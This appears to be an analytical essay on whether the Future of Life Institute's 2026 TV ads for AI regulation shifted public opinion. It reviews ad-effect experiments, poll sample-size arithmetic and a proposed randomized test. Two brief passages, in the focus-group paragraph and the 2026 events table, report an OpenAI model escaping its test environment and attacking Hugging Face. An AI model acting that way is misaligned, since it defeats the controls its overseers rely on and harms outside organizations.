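To measure an ad's effect, researchers choose at random who sees it, then compare those people with everyone else. The easiest way is to show the ad in an online survey and ask questions right afterwards. Surveys like this tend to exaggerate the effect, because participants actually watch the ad and have no time to forget it.

Even so, the effects are small. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports the same kind of survey experiment, repeated in 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Each time, some people saw campaign ads and others saw a car insurance ad. Across 59 experiments with 49 ads and 34,000 people, the average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. Attack ads did about as well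 as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. A later correction, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, fixes eight numbers in the paper but doesn't change either average.

Hewitt and colleagues studied a larger set of 617 ads, which 51 left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average ad moved voting intentions by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and by 2.3 points in other races in 2018. Some ads worked much better than others, but the usual theories about emotion, facts and tone were poor predictors of which ones. So the vagueness of "Hands" is not a good reason to assume it failed.

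The best-known test on real television took place in Texas in January 2006, when Governor Rick Perry was running for re-election. Perry's campaign let researchers randomize when its ads would start and how much airtime they would get in 18 of the state's 20 media markets (areas that receive the same local stations). *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) tracked opinion with a telephone poll. J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, reports in its summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, that Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the ads ran, but that the gain had disappeared a week later.

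Perry's main ad resembled "Hands", with proud images of ordinary citizens and few specifics. Such an ad can evidently work for a week, but Perry could buy much more airtime than FLI. His heaviest schedule would have cost about $3 million a week across Texas, which had roughly 23 million residents, or 13 cents per resident each week. FLI reportedly spent 11 cents per resident in North Carolina over the whole campaign, and airtime cost more by 2026.

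The most pessimistic estimate comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). The paper combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones, and concluded that mail, phone calls and canvassing have an average effect of zero on whom people vote for in general elections. Its best guess for television and online ads was also zero, though there was less evidence for these. Campaigning months before an election sometimes persuaded people, but the effect wore off before they voted.

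### What carries over to issue ads

Kalla and Broockman argue that ads rarely matter in a general election because most voters follow their party and have already heard the arguments. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose. AI regulation was more like a ballot measure, since Republicans and Democrats wanted guardrails in nearly equal numbers, so FLI's ads may have had a better chance of persuading people than general election ads do.

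The closest test of FLI's method is Kalla and Broockman's *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021), the first field experiment on interest groups' television ads about issues. They randomly assigned 31,404 voters to see three weeks of ads about either immigration or transgender rights. Three of the four ads barely changed opinions. The fourth, which featured an older Christian couple who opposed denying services to LGBTQ people, changed opinions while it was on the air, but the effect faded within a day of the last broadcast. According to Khan in *Interest Groups and TV Ads*, none of the ads seemed to make people more willing to take political action.

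The experiment included households in Michigan and North Carolina, two of the states in FLI's campaign, and the average household saw the ads about 20 times. At $30 per thousand showings, FLI's spending in North Carolina would have bought about nine showings per household. Viewers in the experiment did remember one fact, that undocumented immigrants pay taxes, but FLI's "Hands" and "Wisdom" contain hardly any facts.

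Other research suggests that FLI could have had more influence on how much people cared about AI than on which side they took. In *The Power of Citizen-Group Public-Policy Advertising*, Bergan and Risner found that issue ads by citizen groups can make the public see an issue as more important, though only among "pockets of voters". This is the most encouraging result for FLI, because voters in the five states mostly agreed with FLI already.

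People may be easier to persuade about unfamiliar policies. In a survey experiment on 1,601 Americans, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), short written messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, far more than the ads for candidates did. The researchers deliberately chose policies that weren't widely discussed or polarized, such as geoengineering and importing drugs. Mandatory testing of AI systems was probably just as unfamiliar to most people in Iowa, so an ad explaining it might have persuaded more people than "Hands" could.

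But messages that have a large effect in a survey can have none in a real campaign. Thad Kousser and colleagues studied a campaign aimed at about 148,000 conservative voters around Houston who were likely to distrust elections. Roughly half received reassuring videos, text messages, cable television ads and postcards. Their trust in elections didn't increase, although similar messages had worked well in surveys, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

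### Messages about AI

Few experiments have tested messages about AI, and most of those measured immediate reactions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested different warnings on 1,063 people. Extinction came behind harms closer to daily life, as it does in the Seismic Foundation's ranking of public concerns, but Trippenbach and Scala work for the foundation, so this isn't independent confirmation. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that helped write the paper, singles out jobs and children in its summary. A warning that works better than one about extinction still may not change anyone's vote.

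People can change their minds about AI a lot if they listen for long enough. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. However, these people had chosen to attend, and their starting estimate was already very high. A 60-second ad in a commercial break also gives viewers much less exposure to the arguments than a talk and discussion.

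Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August, in which people gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages. The argument for guardrails that worked with both conservatives and liberals started with current problems, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment and hacked other organizations, and ended with possible catastrophes. FLI's ads cover only the first stage, and FLI made them before the OpenAI incident.

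### Why an ordinary poll would miss the effect

Suppose the ads raised support for regulation from 75% to 77%, which would be a good result by the standards of these experiments. To find that difference by polling people in states with and without the ads, a pollster would need this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 7,150

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the poll an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the required sample grows quickly as the effect gets smaller.

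| Support without ads | Support with ads | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 85% | 250 |
| 75% | 80% | 1,090 |
| 75% | 77% | 7,150 |
| 75% | 76% | 29,000 |

A normal state poll has perhaps 500 people. Two polls of that size could reliably detect only a gap of about 7 points.

Real polls are also less precise than the formula implies, because pollsters give some answers more weight to make the sample match the population. The AI Policy Institute put the margin of error for its June poll of about 1,000 voters at 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. At that precision, each group would need about 13,000 people.

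A bigger problem is that support differed by as much as 13 points between states before the ads started, so a two-point gap between states with and without ads wouldn't show that the ads had worked. A pollster would have to compare how much support changed in each group. Detecting a two-point effect this way, with separate samples before and after, would take about 14,500 people in each of four samples, or 58,000 interviews.

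The AI Policy Institute happened to collect a baseline for such a comparison. Its February poll included four states that were about to get FLI's ads and four that weren't, with roughly 2,000 people in each group. A repeat of the poll in March could have detected an effect of about 5 points, but nobody seems to have run one, and the institute's June poll was national.

### A test that could have worked

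FLI could have copied the Texas experiment. Its five states have about two dozen media markets, so it could have done the following:

1. Group similar markets together and draw lots to decide when the ads start in each one, leaving some without ads until the end.
2. Interview voters in every market before the ads start, then interview the same people again while the ads are running, without mentioning the ads.
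3. Ask which issues matter most to them before asking anything about AI, to measure salience as well as support.
4. Keep interviewing for several weeks after the ads stop, to see whether the effect lasts.

Interviewing the same people twice removes much of the noise, because each person's first answer serves as a baseline. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used this method to test reading material, including a set of articles about severe risks from AI.

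With only two dozen markets, though, a factory closure or a fight over a data center in one of them could distort the results. Withholding the ads from randomly chosen households, as Kalla and Broockman did, would have been more precise, and streaming services make this fairly easy. Finding a two-point effect would then have taken about 14,300 interviews, or fewer if the same people were interviewed more than once. At $20 each, 14,300 interviews would have cost $286,000, less than 4% of FLI's maximum budget. Hewitt and colleagues calculated that a campaign can gain by spending more than 10% of its media budget on testing, or more than $800,000 for FLI.

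A poll of voters would not measure the ads' effect on a legislator who saw them and worried about what voters might think. To measure that, FLI would have needed to interview legislators and their staff, who might not have answered honestly.

### What else happened in 2026

The ads competed for attention with an extraordinary year of news about AI:

| When | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February and March | The Pentagon suspended its work with Anthropic after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its AI |
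| April | Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and Wall Street |
| May | Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a major statement of Catholic teaching, was about AI |
| July | An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face |
| September | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone |

The dispute with the Pentagon reached a crisis point less than three weeks after FLI's ads began, so even a poll in early March could not easily have separated their effects on public opinion.

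Coxon's warning probably had the biggest effect on politicians. It got 142 million views on X within about 36 hours, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, more than half the showings FLI could have bought with its entire budget. But a view on X can last only a moment, and many viewers were presumably not American. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still worked there, then put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz called the risks "dangerous and frightening".

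Axios reported that before that, much of the backlash was about jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers. Activists put the two kinds of worry together. 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, a page that asks people to phone Congress, cites energy costs and strained power grids alongside bioweapons and the warnings of AI executives.

Layoffs frightened people too, whether or not AI caused them. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng complains in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that companies were blaming AI for job cuts they made because they had hired too many people. If so, people were hearing the message of "Hands" from employers as well as from the campaign.

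### Did the campaign contribute?

Some of the strongest claims that such campaigns work come from their opponents. Ng thinks groups opposed to AI test messages to find out what alarms people, and that lobbyists and politicians then spread them. He compares this with the oil industry's efforts to make people fear nuclear power. David Sacks's complaint about "doomers" rests on the same idea. But both men support the AI industry, and it suits them to treat the public's worry as something campaigners manufactured. Ng's example also involves years of messaging, while most of FLI's known spending on these ads was in the spring.

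A more plausible case for FLI is that the ads helped people interpret later events. Someone who had seen "Wisdom" in March might have paid more attention to Coxon in September. By then FLI had also built a coalition and published its principles, so politicians looking for a response to the alarm had allies and ideas available. This could be true, but the coalition and the principles deserve more credit than the ads.

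The timing suggests that the ads had little effect. Pew's measure of concern about AI was no higher in June 2026, four months after the launch, than in 2023. The biggest change among politicians came after the July incident and Coxon's resignation. If the effects of FLI's ads faded as fast as those of the ads in the experiments, little would have remained by then. The alarm also spread far beyond the five states, and it was about extinction rather than the subjects of the ads.

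Events would therefore probably have produced nearly all of the shift without the campaign. The ads may still have had some effect. If they persuaded half a percent of the roughly 24 million adults in the five states, they reached about 120,000 people, at $67 each if FLI spent the full $8 million. That would be a reasonable price if those people still cared when their legislators voted, rather than forgetting within a week.

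Iowa's Senate did vote on its chatbot bill soon enough, but the vote was unanimous, so the ads can't have decided it. The ads could more easily have affected the closer vote on Maine's chatbot bill, but that bill died.
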